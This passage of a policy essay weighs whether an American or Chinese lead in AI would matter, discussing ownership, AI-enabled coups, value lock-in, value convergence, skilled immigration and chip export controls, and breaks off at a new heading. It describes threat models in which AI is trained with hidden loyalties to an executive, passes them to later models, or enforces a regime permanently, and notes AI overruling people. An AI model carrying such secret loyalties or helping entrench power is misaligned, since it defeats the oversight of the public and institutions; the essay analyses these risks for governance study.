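Both sides of the dispute were American, and a Brazilian who might be a target of American intelligence had little to gain whichever side won. Anthropic's terms already allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and to analyze foreign intelligence, and the limit on mass surveillance protected only Americans.

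The Chinese government has more direct means of controlling companies. In November 2020, its regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's huge share sale two days before trading was due to begin, shortly after Ant's founder, Jack Ma, criticised them. Ant had much less opportunity to fight back in court than Anthropic did. A Chinese AI company would probably find it harder to defy its government, so s may be higher if China leads.

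### Giving foreigners a share

If companies in one or two countries build AGI, people elsewhere could buy shares in them. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that companies develop AGI with shareholders from many countries, under stronger corporate governance and government rules. International agreements could supplement this. Alternatives include a government project modelled on the Manhattan Project and an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre.

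Wide ownership of AI companies would make it matter less which country leads when it comes to who gets rich. Kenya, for example, has about 0.7 per cent of the world's people. At a valuation of $900 billion, 0.7 per cent of Anthropic would cost $6.3 billion, or roughly 5 per cent of Kenya's annual output. That is a lot of money for Kenya, though it would be a small price if AI companies come to earn a large part of the world's income. But most Kenyans have no savings to invest, and their government has other urgent uses for the money.

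Shares would give foreigners much less influence over decisions. The host government could still regulate the company, tax its profits or give its best model to the army. Bostrom wants to reduce the risk of expropriation, because a host government could otherwise take the company just as it became most valuable. Foreign investors would have to trust that government's courts, and they would have less reason to in a country where political orders override property rights. The host country would therefore help determine whether a foreign share was worth anything.

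### A small group that takes over the leading country

Governments could remain powerful but come under the control of a few people. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how this could happen once AI surpasses the best human experts at skills such as strategy, weapons design and hacking.

Today a coup needs many people's cooperation. In August 1991 Communist hardliners detained the Soviet president and sent tanks into Moscow. Officers of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Davidson and colleagues describe several ways in which AI could remove this obstacle:

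- **Open loyalty to one person.** A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only the head of state. No officer would be left to refuse an illegal order.
- **Secret loyalty.** A company executive could train AI to seem obedient to the law while serving the executive. If that AI helped to build later models, it could pass the loyalty on, and the government might buy those models for its own army.
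- **Exclusive access.** A few people could have sole use of AI that plans, persuades and hacks better than anyone else. They could build up their power with it until they were ready for a coup, or use it to create secret loyalties that nobody else could detect.

Forethought's summary, *AI-enabled coups*, identifies leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage such a coup. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson distinguishes coups by the executive branch from coups by companies. A president already has legal authority over the army but may not understand the AI, while a company's chief executive may understand the AI but would first have to get it into the army.

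How soon either could succeed depends partly on robots, which are still far behind AI's mental skills. As long as armed forces consist mainly of people, plotters need some of those people to cooperate. They might not need many, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A fast transition would also make exclusive access more valuable, since a company's staff could get far ahead of the public by using a new model a few months early.

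To prevent coups, Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to enforce rules against misuse, check models for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several groups. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Developers could also train military AI to refuse to take part in a coup, as the officers in Moscow did, but the Washington ruling could make this safeguard harder to adopt. On Katsas's reading, officials who disliked such training could treat it as manipulation and exclude the developer. The Pentagon asked only for lawful uses, and a coup is unlawful, but a president attempting one would probably insist that it was legal.

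Nationalising AI companies would protect the state from corporate plotters but make the executive more dangerous. A government can restrain a company that grows too strong, but nobody inside the country can restrain a government project in the same way. *AGI and World Government* suggests that foreign countries could restrain it by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment until they got access to the model. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes an internal check, a board of technical experts with authority from Congress to block the project's key decisions, but this would help only if the president obeyed the board.

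It would still matter which country led, because plotters would be taking over that country's army and data centres. Whether they succeeded would depend on its judges, officers and journalists, and on how many independent AI companies it had.

### New political forms

People who ask whether America or China will lead in AI could be making a mistake, because AI could change what a country is. An educated European in 1750 might have made a similar mistake by asking whether the Bourbons or the Habsburgs would dominate the coming centuries. By the end of 1918, neither family ruled in Paris or Vienna, industrial workers had formed unions and mass parties, and many countries had given the vote to men without property.

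The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that European elites gave poorer people the vote largely to prevent revolution. If so, AI could weaken democracy by making workers and soldiers less necessary. A government that gets its income from machines and its security from robots has less reason to listen to its citizens. The United States could keep its name, flag and borders even though its people no longer chose its rulers.

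States came through the Industrial Revolution far stronger, partly because it gave them railways, telegraphs and much more income to tax. The British government spent about a tenth of national output in the late nineteenth century and spends more than two-fifths now. Parliament and the US Constitution both survived industrialization. The effects of Britain's early lead also persisted despite new political forms. Around 1920 Britain ruled about a quarter of the world's people, and many of its former colonies still use its language and a version of its law.

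Those changes also took more than a century. In a fast transition, the decisive choices about AI would probably come before any new forms of government, and the people who made those choices would do much to shape the new forms. This gives existing governments an advantage, though perhaps only a formal one. A minister who spent five minutes on each recommendation from an AI could consider about 100 in a working day. If the AI produced thousands a day, the minister would have to approve most of them unread, and the people who had trained the AI would have more influence than the minister.

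Smaller countries would be the first to lose control in this way. If Kenya's ministries ran on American or Chinese AI, a foreign company or government could influence thousands of decisions that Kenyan officials had no time to check. Power to decide might then pass from the Kenyan state to the leading state, which would decide more than ever. Which country led would matter more to Kenyans as their own state weakened.

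AI systems could also become political actors. Pavel and colleagues, who discussed their scenarios with technologists, officials and scholars, warn that AI could have motives unlike those of any government or company. If such systems overruled people, that would be loss of control; otherwise, somebody would have chosen what the systems were for.

### Whether power would lose its meaning

Some people who expect superintelligence soon go further and argue that a high position would be worthless afterwards. They think misaligned AI would kill everyone, including the head of the company that built it, while aligned AI would give everyone a life so good that being the head of OpenAI would hardly improve it. The builders' values might affect the details, but those differences are tiny compared with the difference between utopia and extinction. On this view, power and money matter now only because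 people can use them to make alignment more likely.

Critics reply that an aligned AI does what its makers intend, which may not be good for everyone else. Defenders of the argument answer that AI researchers in California would want the AI to serve everyone alive, and would blow the whistle on a boss who asked for anything else. Even if that is true, it depends on the culture of one place and on employees' freedom to speak there, which is a reason to care where people build superintelligence.

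Other critics doubt that abundance would abolish inequality. Status among one's peers would still be scarce, and so would land in a particular place. If scientists learned to copy human minds digitally, only the rich might be able to afford it at first, and they could later run far more copies of themselves than anyone else. A well-aligned AI could correct such inequality, but only if somebody had given it that aim.

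They also disagree about what a person with unlimited power would do. Optimists, like Scott Alexander, expect that a ruler who was rich and safe from any threat would treat people well. Pessimists reply that a ruler can do harm without malice. Someone who did not need other people and spent decades in artificial worlds might stop thinking about everyone else, and an AI that served only this person could use up the resources other people lived on.

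The argument leaves out the influence of the people who decide what the AI will pursue, though it could be right that wealth and office would be of little use after the transition. The 55 delegates who drafted the US Constitution in 1787 gained no special powers from writing it, but their agreement to count three-fifths of enslaved people when allotting seats in Congress, which gave slave states extra power, lasted until after the Civil War. A superintelligence's aims could be much harder to change than the Constitution was.

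### When the country of origin would stop mattering

A company could make its home country nearly irrelevant if it spread its data centres and factories over so many countries that no government could coerce it. No leading AI company is close to that today. A company attempting this would have to become independent before its government noticed and intervened, and its founders would probably still bring aims and habits from home. The leading country would still matter after a coup or under a new political form, because its institutions affect who gains power and what that person can do with it.

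The formula understates this because its influence term counts only power that a state wields. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a small group would seize control in 5 per cent of futures in which country A leads and 20 per cent of those in which country B leads. Suppose also that its rule would be 40 units worse than either country's ordinary government. With the earlier values of 0.8 for c and 0.25 for k, having A lead instead of B would be worth 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.15 × 40 = 1.2, slightly more than the whole influence term in the original example. Which country leads could therefore matter even to someone who saw no difference between the two governments.

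Under the argument from abundance, the country of origin would not matter if everyone likely to build superintelligence would give it much the same aims. But then the argument would not require states to disappear, because d, the difference between the outcomes that rival leaders would bring about, would already be close to zero.

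## Whether the outcome would differ under American and Chinese leadership

If humans keep control of AI and the leading state decides how to use it, the value of leading depends largely on d, the difference between the outcomes under American and Chinese leadership. Estimating d requires judging how each government would treat its own people and everyone else, and how long the effects would last.

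### Autocracy without human limits

Autocrats and coup plotters now rely on soldiers and officials, who may refuse orders they find too cruel. Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that AI would remove this limit. Armed drones could follow every citizen. A powerful enough model could read all the world's electronic messages and list everyone who disagreed with the government, including people who had never said so openly. A personal AI could use what it had learned about someone over years to gradually reshape all their opinions.

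Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party. China is second only to the United States in AI, and its government already runs a high-tech surveillance state, which it has used to repress the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. His next concern is democracies with advanced AI. They normally have safeguards that stop armies and intelligence agencies from acting against the public, but AI tools need so few operators that a handful of officials might get around those safeguards. For instance, he thinks the US Constitution would probably allow the government to record every conversation in the street. In the past nobody could have listened to them all, but AI could transcribe them and assess each speaker's loyalty.

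Amodei therefore wants democracies to forbid mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home while using AI to defend themselves against autocracies. It may be hard to use AI for defense without risking those abuses at home, and Anthropic's products could help strengthen autocracy in the United States, the country he wants to stay ahead. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* noted that Anthropic then had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and that US immigration agents use software from Palantir, an Anthropic partner, to track down migrants.

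Amodei's argument is strongest for people in China, who he accepts would probably suffer most from the Communist Party's use of AI. But China has its own AI and could use it on them even if the United States stayed ahead. Amodei also fears that several equally strong powers might each repress their own people, who would have no powerful AI to help them resist. An American lead would help people in China only if the US government used it to change how the Party governs. He hopes that a coalition of democracies could do this, partly by using intelligence services to weaken autocracies from within. Trying this against China would be dangerous because it has nuclear weapons.

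### Whether China would impose its system on others

*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* objects that autocracy is an internal characteristic of a country. On this view, people elsewhere should ask whether the country is aggressive, and a peaceful autocracy may threaten its neighbours less than an aggressive democracy.

*China Derangement Syndrome*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, separates three things that Americans might fear from a Chinese lead: China could overthrow other governments, become so rich and admired that other countries copied its system, or become so strong that nobody could overthrow the Communist Party. The last would be a loss only to people who wanted to overthrow the Party. The post finds little evidence for the first fear. China has one foreign military base, in Djibouti, and one mutual-defence treaty, with North Korea, while the United States has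 more than 700 bases and dozens of allies. The post also quotes former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger, who thought that Americans felt obliged to spread their values everywhere and that China did not claim its institutions were relevant to other countries.

Replies to the post noted that it did not mention Taiwan, a self-governing island of about 23 million people that China claims. China also fought in Korea, India and Vietnam between 1950 and 1979 and clashed with the Soviet Union. It has had little ability to send armies across oceans, so its restraint in distant places may only reflect weakness. *China Derangement Syndrome* itself raises a similar doubt. In 1895 the United States had almost no army and had barely left its own continent, but three years later it took the Philippines and Puerto Rico from Spain.

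People know how the United States behaves when it is the strongest power. It has overthrown governments, including Iraq's in 2003, but it has also defended dozens of countries for decades without trying to annex them. Nobody knows how China would behave with a similar advantage. That makes the difference between the two outcomes, d, very uncertain, and someone who wants to avoid the worst outcomes may prefer the country with the longer record, even if they dislike much of it.

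### How lock-in could make the difference permanent

Lock-in is a state of affairs, such as a regime or set of values, so durable that later generations cannot change it. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) explains why this has been so rare. Rulers died, they could not choose the values of the next generation, and they could not rely on institutions to carry out their wishes after them. With AGI, a dominant government could overcome these obstacles. It could lock in a constitution as follows:

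1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to pursue its enforcement as a goal.
2. It gives the AGI enough power to enforce the constitution, for example by making all police and military robots obey it.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. As the AGI learns and changes, the government reloads an original copy to check that the newer versions still have the same aims.

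The last step would be like bringing back James Madison to ask him what the US Constitution means. Rulers might also extend their own lives or copy their minds. Forethought imagines Stalin filling the police, the army and the leadership with copies of himself. Rulers could also design their successors and citizens, since most new minds would probably be AI. A population designed to approve of its rulers would never rebel, so the rulers would not need to watch it, and outsiders might mistake lock-in for freedom.

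A government does not need all these tools at the start. If it can secure its power for 10 years, it may use those years to secure the next 20, and those to secure the next 40. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The decisive moment could therefore come well before anyone has the technology to make a regime permanent.

Even a modest difference between two regimes can have a very large total effect if it lasts. A regime with a 2 per cent chance of ending each year will last 50 years on average. If lock-in cut that chance to 0.01 per cent, the regime would last 10,000 years on average, and the same yearly harm would add up to 200 times as much.

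The economist Robin Hanson objected in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that dominated the Earth would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years, so permanent rule is not at issue, but a billion years is long enough for the choice of regime to matter enormously. A better objection is that a government would have to avoid every serious mistake and leadership split while building the system. Forethought expects superintelligent advice to make such mistakes much rarer, but nobody has tested whether AI can keep an institution's aims stable even for decades.

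An American government might also want lock-in. Its leaders could argue that leaving open the possibility of a future dictatorship would be reckless. But American voters can change their government every four years, so they might be able to stop it from locking in a bad policy. This advantage shrinks in a fast transition. In a November 2026 forecast separate from the *AI 2027* scenario, the AI Futures Project's researchers all thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. The next presidential election is not until November 2028, so much could happen before voters had a say.

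### If AI changes both political systems

Both countries' institutions could change so much that their present differences become a poor guide to whether the outcome would differ. The table shows how some sceptics of the AI race judge each possibility, assuming that AI obeys at least one person and matters at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

| What happens after superintelligence | What decides how good the outcome is | Which leader they prefer |
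|---|---|---|
| One person rules the world through AI | That person's character | Neither |
| One AI rules for the benefit of a wide group | How widely its designers care about others | Neither clearly |
| Several projects reach the same level | Being first brings no lasting advantage | Neither |
| An AI company becomes a world government and its shareholders hold the power | Who can buy voting shares, and how fair the courts are | United States, somewhat |
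| Attack adverts and foreign manipulation decide elections | How easily outsiders can sway the government | China, slightly |
| Elites no longer need the public's cooperation | Culture, since both governments are authoritarian | United States, slightly |
| AI gives voters or Party members excellent advice | Whether they want ordinary people to live well | Neither clearly |
| AI stays out of politics and governments hardly change | Today's institutions | United States, clearly |

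They think the last possibility is the least likely, and they conclude with only a minor preference for an American lead. Some of the other judgements are open to dispute. China's small professional elite may be harder to mislead with television adverts than American voters, but the Party's Central Committee has only about 200 full members, and a foreign power with superhuman persuasion might find it easier to influence them than 150 million voters. And if AI advises only Party members on how to govern well, everyone else still has to hope that the members share their interests.

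The sceptics' main argument, in the first row, is that leaders vary far more within each country than between the two. They regard Deng Xiaoping and Ronald Reagan as fairly decent rulers, but have little confidence in the people who now lead China, the United States or OpenAI. Deng is a contentious example because he approved the violent suppression of the Tiananmen protests in 1989. Critics also say he granted economic freedoms to rescue the Communist Party after Mao Zedong's disasters.

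Even if leaders vary that much, d need not be small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average outcome is 5 units better under American leaders than under Chinese ones, and that outcomes in each country are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 30. A randomly chosen American leader would then produce a better outcome than a randomly chosen Chinese one only 55 per cent of the time, but d would still be 5, half its value in the original example. The variation does imply that people could gain a great deal by improving who comes to power within the leading country. Replacing an average leader there with one a standard deviation better would improve the outcome six times as much as changing which country leads.

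Institutions also affect how much harm a bad leader can do. During the Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials greatly exaggerated their harvests, the state took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved. The sceptics expect a superintelligence to tell rulers the truth, because it would have less reason to flatter them than officials do. That could prevent disasters that rulers don't intend, but it would also make deliberate harm more efficient.

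### Whether secure rulers would stop repressing people

Much of the case for a small difference relies on an argument that Scott Alexander also made, that rulers who can't be overthrown have little reason to oppress people. If drones could harmlessly disable anyone who took up arms, the Party might not care what people said. Even a slightly kind ruler could do a lot of good with superhuman advice on how to help people.

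Authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control once they were secure. Mao was the unchallenged leader of China when he launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966, and he used his authority to set students and workers against teachers, officials and each other. A ruler who enjoys cruelty will also continue it when nobody can resist, and Forethought says that the people most likely to become global dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic.

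This argument applies to an American dictator too, so it bears on whether the outcome would differ only if one country is more likely to produce a dictator. China already concentrates power in one party and, increasingly, in one man. The United States has courts, state governments and a free press that an aspiring dictator would have to defeat. These institutions make the worst outcomes less likely under an American lead, but how much less likely depends on whether they still work when the transition comes.

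### Who counts as a member of the nation

Tomás B. asked in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (2025) what someone who is neither American nor Chinese should expect from an AI that served either state. Many replies compared the two governments' morals, but some of the best arguments were about who could influence each government and whom it would include.

One argument for a difference is that the United States has a much broader idea than China of who can belong. It grants citizenship to nearly a million immigrants a year, from almost every country, and their children are usually citizens from birth. China grants citizenship to almost nobody outside the Chinese diaspora. An American AI that served the national interest would therefore serve people with relatives in nearly every country, who could vote and campaign on their relatives' behalf.

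But most foreigners will never become American, however open the country is in principle. A non-American who replied to *China Derangement Syndrome* complained that several Americans, including employees of AI companies, had told him to worry less about American surveillance of foreigners. The United States also cancelled most of its foreign aid agency's programmes in 2025. An AI that served only its own country's citizens would serve about 4 per cent of the world's people if it were American and 17 per cent if it were Chinese, so in either case most people would have to rely on the leading country's generosity.

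Some people who replied to Tomás B. thought China would share the gains from AI more equally. Xi Jinping has campaigned for "common prosperity" and says he wants to reduce inequality. But he opposes what he calls "welfarism", and in recessions he has preferred spending on industry to giving money to households. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse if it did?* (2026) argues that the best guide to how a country will share its future wealth is how it shares its wealth now, and predicts that American AI will help lock in an oligarchy. Another person who replied was more hopeful about the United States, because voters who had lost their jobs to AI could elect a government that redistributed the profits from AI.

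A different reply was that this probably wouldn't matter, because a superintelligence would be so far above humans that the differences between their political systems would be trivial by comparison. Neither the *Communist Manifesto* nor the *Federalist Papers*, which defended the US Constitution in 1787 and 1788, addressed minds with godlike power. But if people keep control, the superintelligence will pursue aims that somebody gave it. A difference between two sets of aims that seems minor today could become much more important when something that powerful carries them out.

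### Whether people's values would converge

Perhaps neither country's present values would last, because people with better knowledge would come to agree about what is good. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) examines this idea in detail. It reports that a surprising number of people who read earlier drafts thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what makes the future valuable and bringing it about. Agreement would lead to a good future only if most people with power reached the same view of what is good, that view was right, and they acted on it.

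Some evidence suggests that American and Chinese values would converge. Americans and Chinese both want health, wealth and safety, and some moral disputes come from disagreement about facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect it to have different effects, and a superintelligence could tell them who is right. Attitudes to slavery and women's rights have also improved in much of the world over the past few centuries.

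Forethought finds these reasons weak. Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree on them without agreeing on what they are for. Once everyone has plenty of both, people will have to decide what to do next, and differences in values that have mattered little so far may lead them to very different choices. Past moral convergence might also have been an accident of who became powerful. If China had industrialised first, modern values might be less individualistic, and people might regard that as progress.

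The essay's main argument is a dilemma about whether there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks. If there are, the right view would probably seem strange to most people, and they might not want to follow it even if they learned what it was. If there are not, people with different starting points have little reason to reach the same view, because they would have to agree on many details, such as which experiences are best and how to weigh one person's happiness against another's freedom.

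Forethought considers it less plausible than it seems that an American would, after long reflection, agree with other Americans but not with Chinese people. Anything about the world that draws Americans towards the truth should also draw Chinese people, and if nothing draws people towards it, Americans would drift apart from one another too. This weakens a common argument for an American lead, which depends on that pattern of agreement. The best remaining reason to prefer one country is that its institutions let more people think, argue and change their minds.

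Convergence is much less likely if the people in power do not want to reflect. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice. With AI, they could choose advisers who never disagreed with them. A dictator could avoid opposing arguments altogether, and might even alter his brain so that he could never doubt his beliefs. Xi has built a body of official doctrine around his own name, which is a bad sign for his willingness to reflect. An American president who demanded loyal AI would create the same problem, though people outside the government could still argue with the government as long as they had free speech.

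### Whether there would be enough for everyone

Even if people never agreed, AI might create so much wealth that every group could have most of what it wanted. If the world economy became 1,000 times larger and the leading country kept 99 per cent of it, the remaining 1 per cent would still be ten times as large as today's whole economy. The leading country could end poverty everywhere at almost no cost to itself, so the world's poor might do about equally well under a slightly generous Chinese or American government.

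Forethought sets out the reasoning behind this hope. A person's tenth house adds less to their life than their first, but helping a tenth stranger does about as much good as helping the first, so people should spend a larger share of any extra money on others as they get richer. The evidence from today's billionaires is discouraging. They own around $16 trillion, which would earn about $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and they give away around $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income.

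New technology could also give selfish people more to spend money on. A ruler might want to live for a million years or fill galaxies with monuments. Some things that people and governments want, such as status, cannot become abundant. The United States and China could both be a thousand times richer and still disagree about who should govern Taiwan.

#### Trading with people who want different things

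Groups could also trade. In one of Forethought's examples, most people want a pleasant version of ordinary life, and a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible in the universe. The majority could take our galaxy and leave the other galaxies to the minority, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to reduce future suffering, explains in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* why such groups often do better by sharing than by fighting for total control. If two groups each have an even chance of winning everything, each can expect half of what it wants. A compromise that gave each 80 per cent would leave both better off.

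But this works only while both sides have something to offer. A country that had won total control would gain nothing from the deal, and a persecuted minority inside it would have nothing to trade. Forethought lists concentrated power as one of the main obstacles to compromise, because the fewer people hold power, the fewer moral views they represent. Threats are another obstacle. If one group cares about animals and another does not, the second could threaten to mistreat animals unless the first gave up its resources. Abundance therefore reduces d a great deal for goods that a government can give away with little sacrifice, but only if the leader is willing to give them. It reduces d much less for freedom or political power, which rulers may not want to share whatever they are offered in return.

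### How the answer changes in a third country

For people in Taiwan, an American lead would be far better than a Chinese one. A Cuban, whose country has been under an American embargo since 1962, might well prefer a Chinese lead. Most people live in countries where the answer is less obvious. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse if it did?*, written by a citizen of an American ally, compares how the two governments use AI now and concludes that a Chinese win would not be much worse. The post still expresses a mild preference for an American lead, but acknowledges that much of the world would understandably disagree. It cites a Gallup poll in which both countries had negative net approval worldwide.

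Foreigners have more ways to influence the American government than the Chinese government. They can lobby Congress, sue in American courts and give evidence to journalists who are free to publish it. This access should make American policy somewhat easier to correct when it harms other countries, though it did not prevent the invasion of Iraq.

A third country may also care less about which power leads than about whether either can dictate to it. During the Cold War, poorer countries could sometimes play the two superpowers off against each other. Egypt, for instance, got Soviet help to build the Aswan High Dam after the United States withdrew its offer. If Kenya could choose between American and Chinese AI, both suppliers would have a reason to offer good terms. Kenya would lose that advantage if either country won outright. A Kenyan might therefore reasonably put d near zero and still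 fear a decisive victory by either side.

### If all future people count equally

Some people think that a person living in a thousand years matters as much as one alive today. If humanity spreads into space, nearly everyone who will ever live is yet to be born, so on this view the treatment of today's citizens is a tiny part of what matters. Some of them expect life to be fairly good for most people even in a future controlled by the Chinese Communist Party. They think superintelligent planners would avoid economic disasters, and leaders who felt secure in power might allow more personal freedom than they do now. They also expect persecuted minorities to be a very small share of the future population, partly because the Party might have assimilated them by force.

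They still prefer an American lead, because they think the best possible future depends on moral ideas that people have not yet had or accepted. Western countries seem more open to such ideas, including concern for animals and for digital minds that might be able to suffer, although the United States also has vast factory farms. Americans give 1.44 per cent of national output to charity, while people in China give 0.03 per cent, the lowest share among 24 countries in one comparison. But the two economies are so different that these figures are weak evidence of how kind people are. Taiwan is a lively democracy with a largely Chinese culture, which suggests that the Party's rule is a bigger obstacle to new ideas than Chinese values are.

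Both populations also include people whose values could do great harm if a superintelligence acted on them. In an online survey, about 16 to 19 per cent of Chinese respondents and 10 to 14 per cent of Americans consistently supported making some people suffer unbearable pain forever. Many participants answered carelessly, and the researchers excluded almost two-thirds of them, so the difference between the countries may not be real. The figures for either country are high enough that giving almost anyone unlimited power would be alarming.

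For someone who counts future people equally, a small difference in how good the future is can matter as much as a large difference in the chance of survival. In *Convergence and Compromise*, the philosopher William MacAskill guesses that the future, if humanity survives, will have 5 to 10 per cent of the value it could have. Suppose that figure were 10 per cent under an American lead and 7 per cent under a Chinese one, and that the chance of survival were 80 per cent in both cases. The expected values would then be 8 and 5.6 per cent of the maximum. Cutting the chance of survival under an American lead from 80 to 56 per cent would cause the same loss. But nobody can measure a difference of three percentage points in the value of the future, and someone who expected a bit more wisdom from China could reverse the result.

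A participant in the forum discussion *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win the AI race?* guessed that roughly two-fifths of the harm from a Chinese win would come from a higher risk of AI takeover and three-fifths from a worse long-run future without a takeover. The participant added that China is most likely to win if the race is close, and that a close race probably makes takeover more likely whoever wins. Some of the danger in futures where China leads would therefore come from the closeness of the race, and would remain if the United States won narrowly.

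## Decisions that depend on the answer

If part of the danger comes from how close the race is, preferring one country does not settle policy. A measure that keeps the United States ahead may also speed up AI, frighten China or leave less time for safety. The table matches five decisions with the premises they depend on. As before, c is the chance that humans keep control, Δc is the leader's effect on that chance, k is the chance that a lead becomes lasting influence, and d is the difference between the outcomes.

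| Decision | What the case for it assumes | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Admit more skilled AI researchers | People still limit the pace of research, and the host country would use a lead well (d or Δc favours it) | AI does nearly all research, or faster progress costs more safety than a wider lead buys |
| Tighten chip export controls | Compute decides who leads, and leads matter (k or Δc is large) | China makes enough chips itself, or the controls provoke a conflict |
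| Require safety tests or slow development | Humans could lose control (c is well below one), and extra time would help | The delay gives the lead to a more reckless developer |
| Make an agreement with the rival | Each side fears disaster more than second place, or can catch the other cheating | Either side could cheat and win before anyone noticed |
| Fund alignment and verification | More work can raise c under any leader | c stays near zero or one whatever anyone does |

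### Skilled immigration

A researcher who leaves a Chinese company for an American one strengthens the leader and weakens the follower. Many researchers prefer to work in countries that respect their rights. Nazi Germany lost Hans Bethe and other physicists who fled and then helped the United States build the atomic bomb. If talented people keep choosing free countries, open immigration helps those countries compete, and most people would rather see them lead.

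The United States has sometimes wasted this advantage. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, lost his security clearance in 1950 because officials suspected him of communism. After five years of confinement and surveillance, he went to China, where he led the development of its ballistic missiles. Openness also has risks. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee, gave the Soviet Union the design of the atomic bomb.

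The main objection to admitting foreign AI researchers is that it makes AI advance faster. Suppose the leader has 60 researchers and the follower has 40, and each researcher achieves 50 per cent more in the leading country because it has more chips. If ten researchers move from the follower to the leader, the leader's research effort rises from 90 units to 105 and the follower's falls from 40 to 30. The leader then does 3.5 times as much research as the follower, up from 2.25 times, but it also does 17 per cent more research than before, so dangerous AI may arrive sooner. Admitting the researchers is worthwhile only if the leader uses some of its wider lead to work on safety.

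Some people who fear losing control of AI have suggested barring immigrants from AI work. This would be hard to enforce, because almost any statistical work can count as machine learning. Companies could also move the jobs abroad. The economist Britta Glennon found in 2023 that American multinationals responded to limits on skilled-worker visas by hiring more people in other countries, including China. A subtler idea is to attract Chinese researchers to places such as Canada, Switzerland or Singapore, which would slow China while speeding up the United States less than if they moved there. This would be partly counterproductive if it also drew people who would otherwise have joined American safety teams.

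The speed of the transition matters more for immigration policy than for the other decisions. If AI becomes better than humans at AI research in 2027, a student who starts a doctorate that year will graduate too late to affect who leads, but an experienced engineer who immigrates now could still make a difference. In a slow transition, the country would gain most from having many ordinary engineers, who spread AI through the economy, as Ding's theory predicts. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new skilled-worker visas, which is hard to reconcile with his view that winning in AI matters most.

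Visas for safety researchers avoid only part of the trade-off, because safety research can also advance commercial AI. Researchers interested in alignment helped develop the training method that made ChatGPT useful enough to sell, and ChatGPT's success drew far more money into AI.

### Chip export controls

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues for export controls by describing two futures. In one, the United States has closed the gaps in its controls, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, those gaps remain, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China then adopts AI in its economy and armed forces faster than its rivals do, and sells cheap AI to much of the world.

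The argument depends on compute giving an advantage that grows. A developer with more chips can run more experiments, so it finds better algorithms, which get more out of its chips. Anthropic wants the government to stop chip smuggling, limit access to foreign data centres and chipmaking equipment, punish distillation by Chinese companies, and promote exports of American AI. It says these measures could secure the longer lead.

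Foreign data centres mattered because American law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. Chinese companies reportedly trained leading models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that it would require licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but would exempt companies based in the United States. The rule took effect three days later, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

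The rest of American policy is less strict. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers can get under licence, though they have ordered few, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Trump has suggested that Nvidia could sell China its newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the best. In his cabinet, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours selling chips to China, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent takes a harder line, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

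#### How much the controls could change

Scott Alexander's 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of the computing power each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China if there were no chip smuggling, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. With generous chip sales to China, it would add only about twice as much.

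These ratios cover only new chips, so they change the total gradually. Suppose the United States starts with 10 units of compute and China with one, and the United States adds another 10 in a year. If smuggling continues, China adds one unit and the ratio stays at 10 to one. Ending all smuggling would raise the ratio to about 15 to one, while generous sales to China would cut it to about 3.3 to one. Loosening the controls could therefore shift the balance more in that year than perfect enforcement could. In a very fast transition, the chips already installed would matter most, and new rules might come too late.

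Critics say that export controls push China to develop its own chips. Trump, for example, has said that if Americans don't sell chips to China, the Chinese will "make them themselves". Alexander replied that China would do so anyway, because it doesn't want to depend on foreign technology for anything important. He expected China to need about ten years to catch up in chips. That would be far too late to matter in a fast transition, so the objection matters only if the transition is slow.

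Another objection is that controls are dangerous because they widen the American lead, which could convince China that it must act soon or lose its chance. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that China might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI if it thought American companies were close to AGI. Controls could also lead Chinese developers to test less thoroughly.

On balance, the controls are easier to justify as a way to keep the present lead than as a way to gain dominance. They help with safety only if American developers use the extra time for safety work. If the developers go faster instead, the controls may lower c in both countries.

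### Safety rules and slowing down

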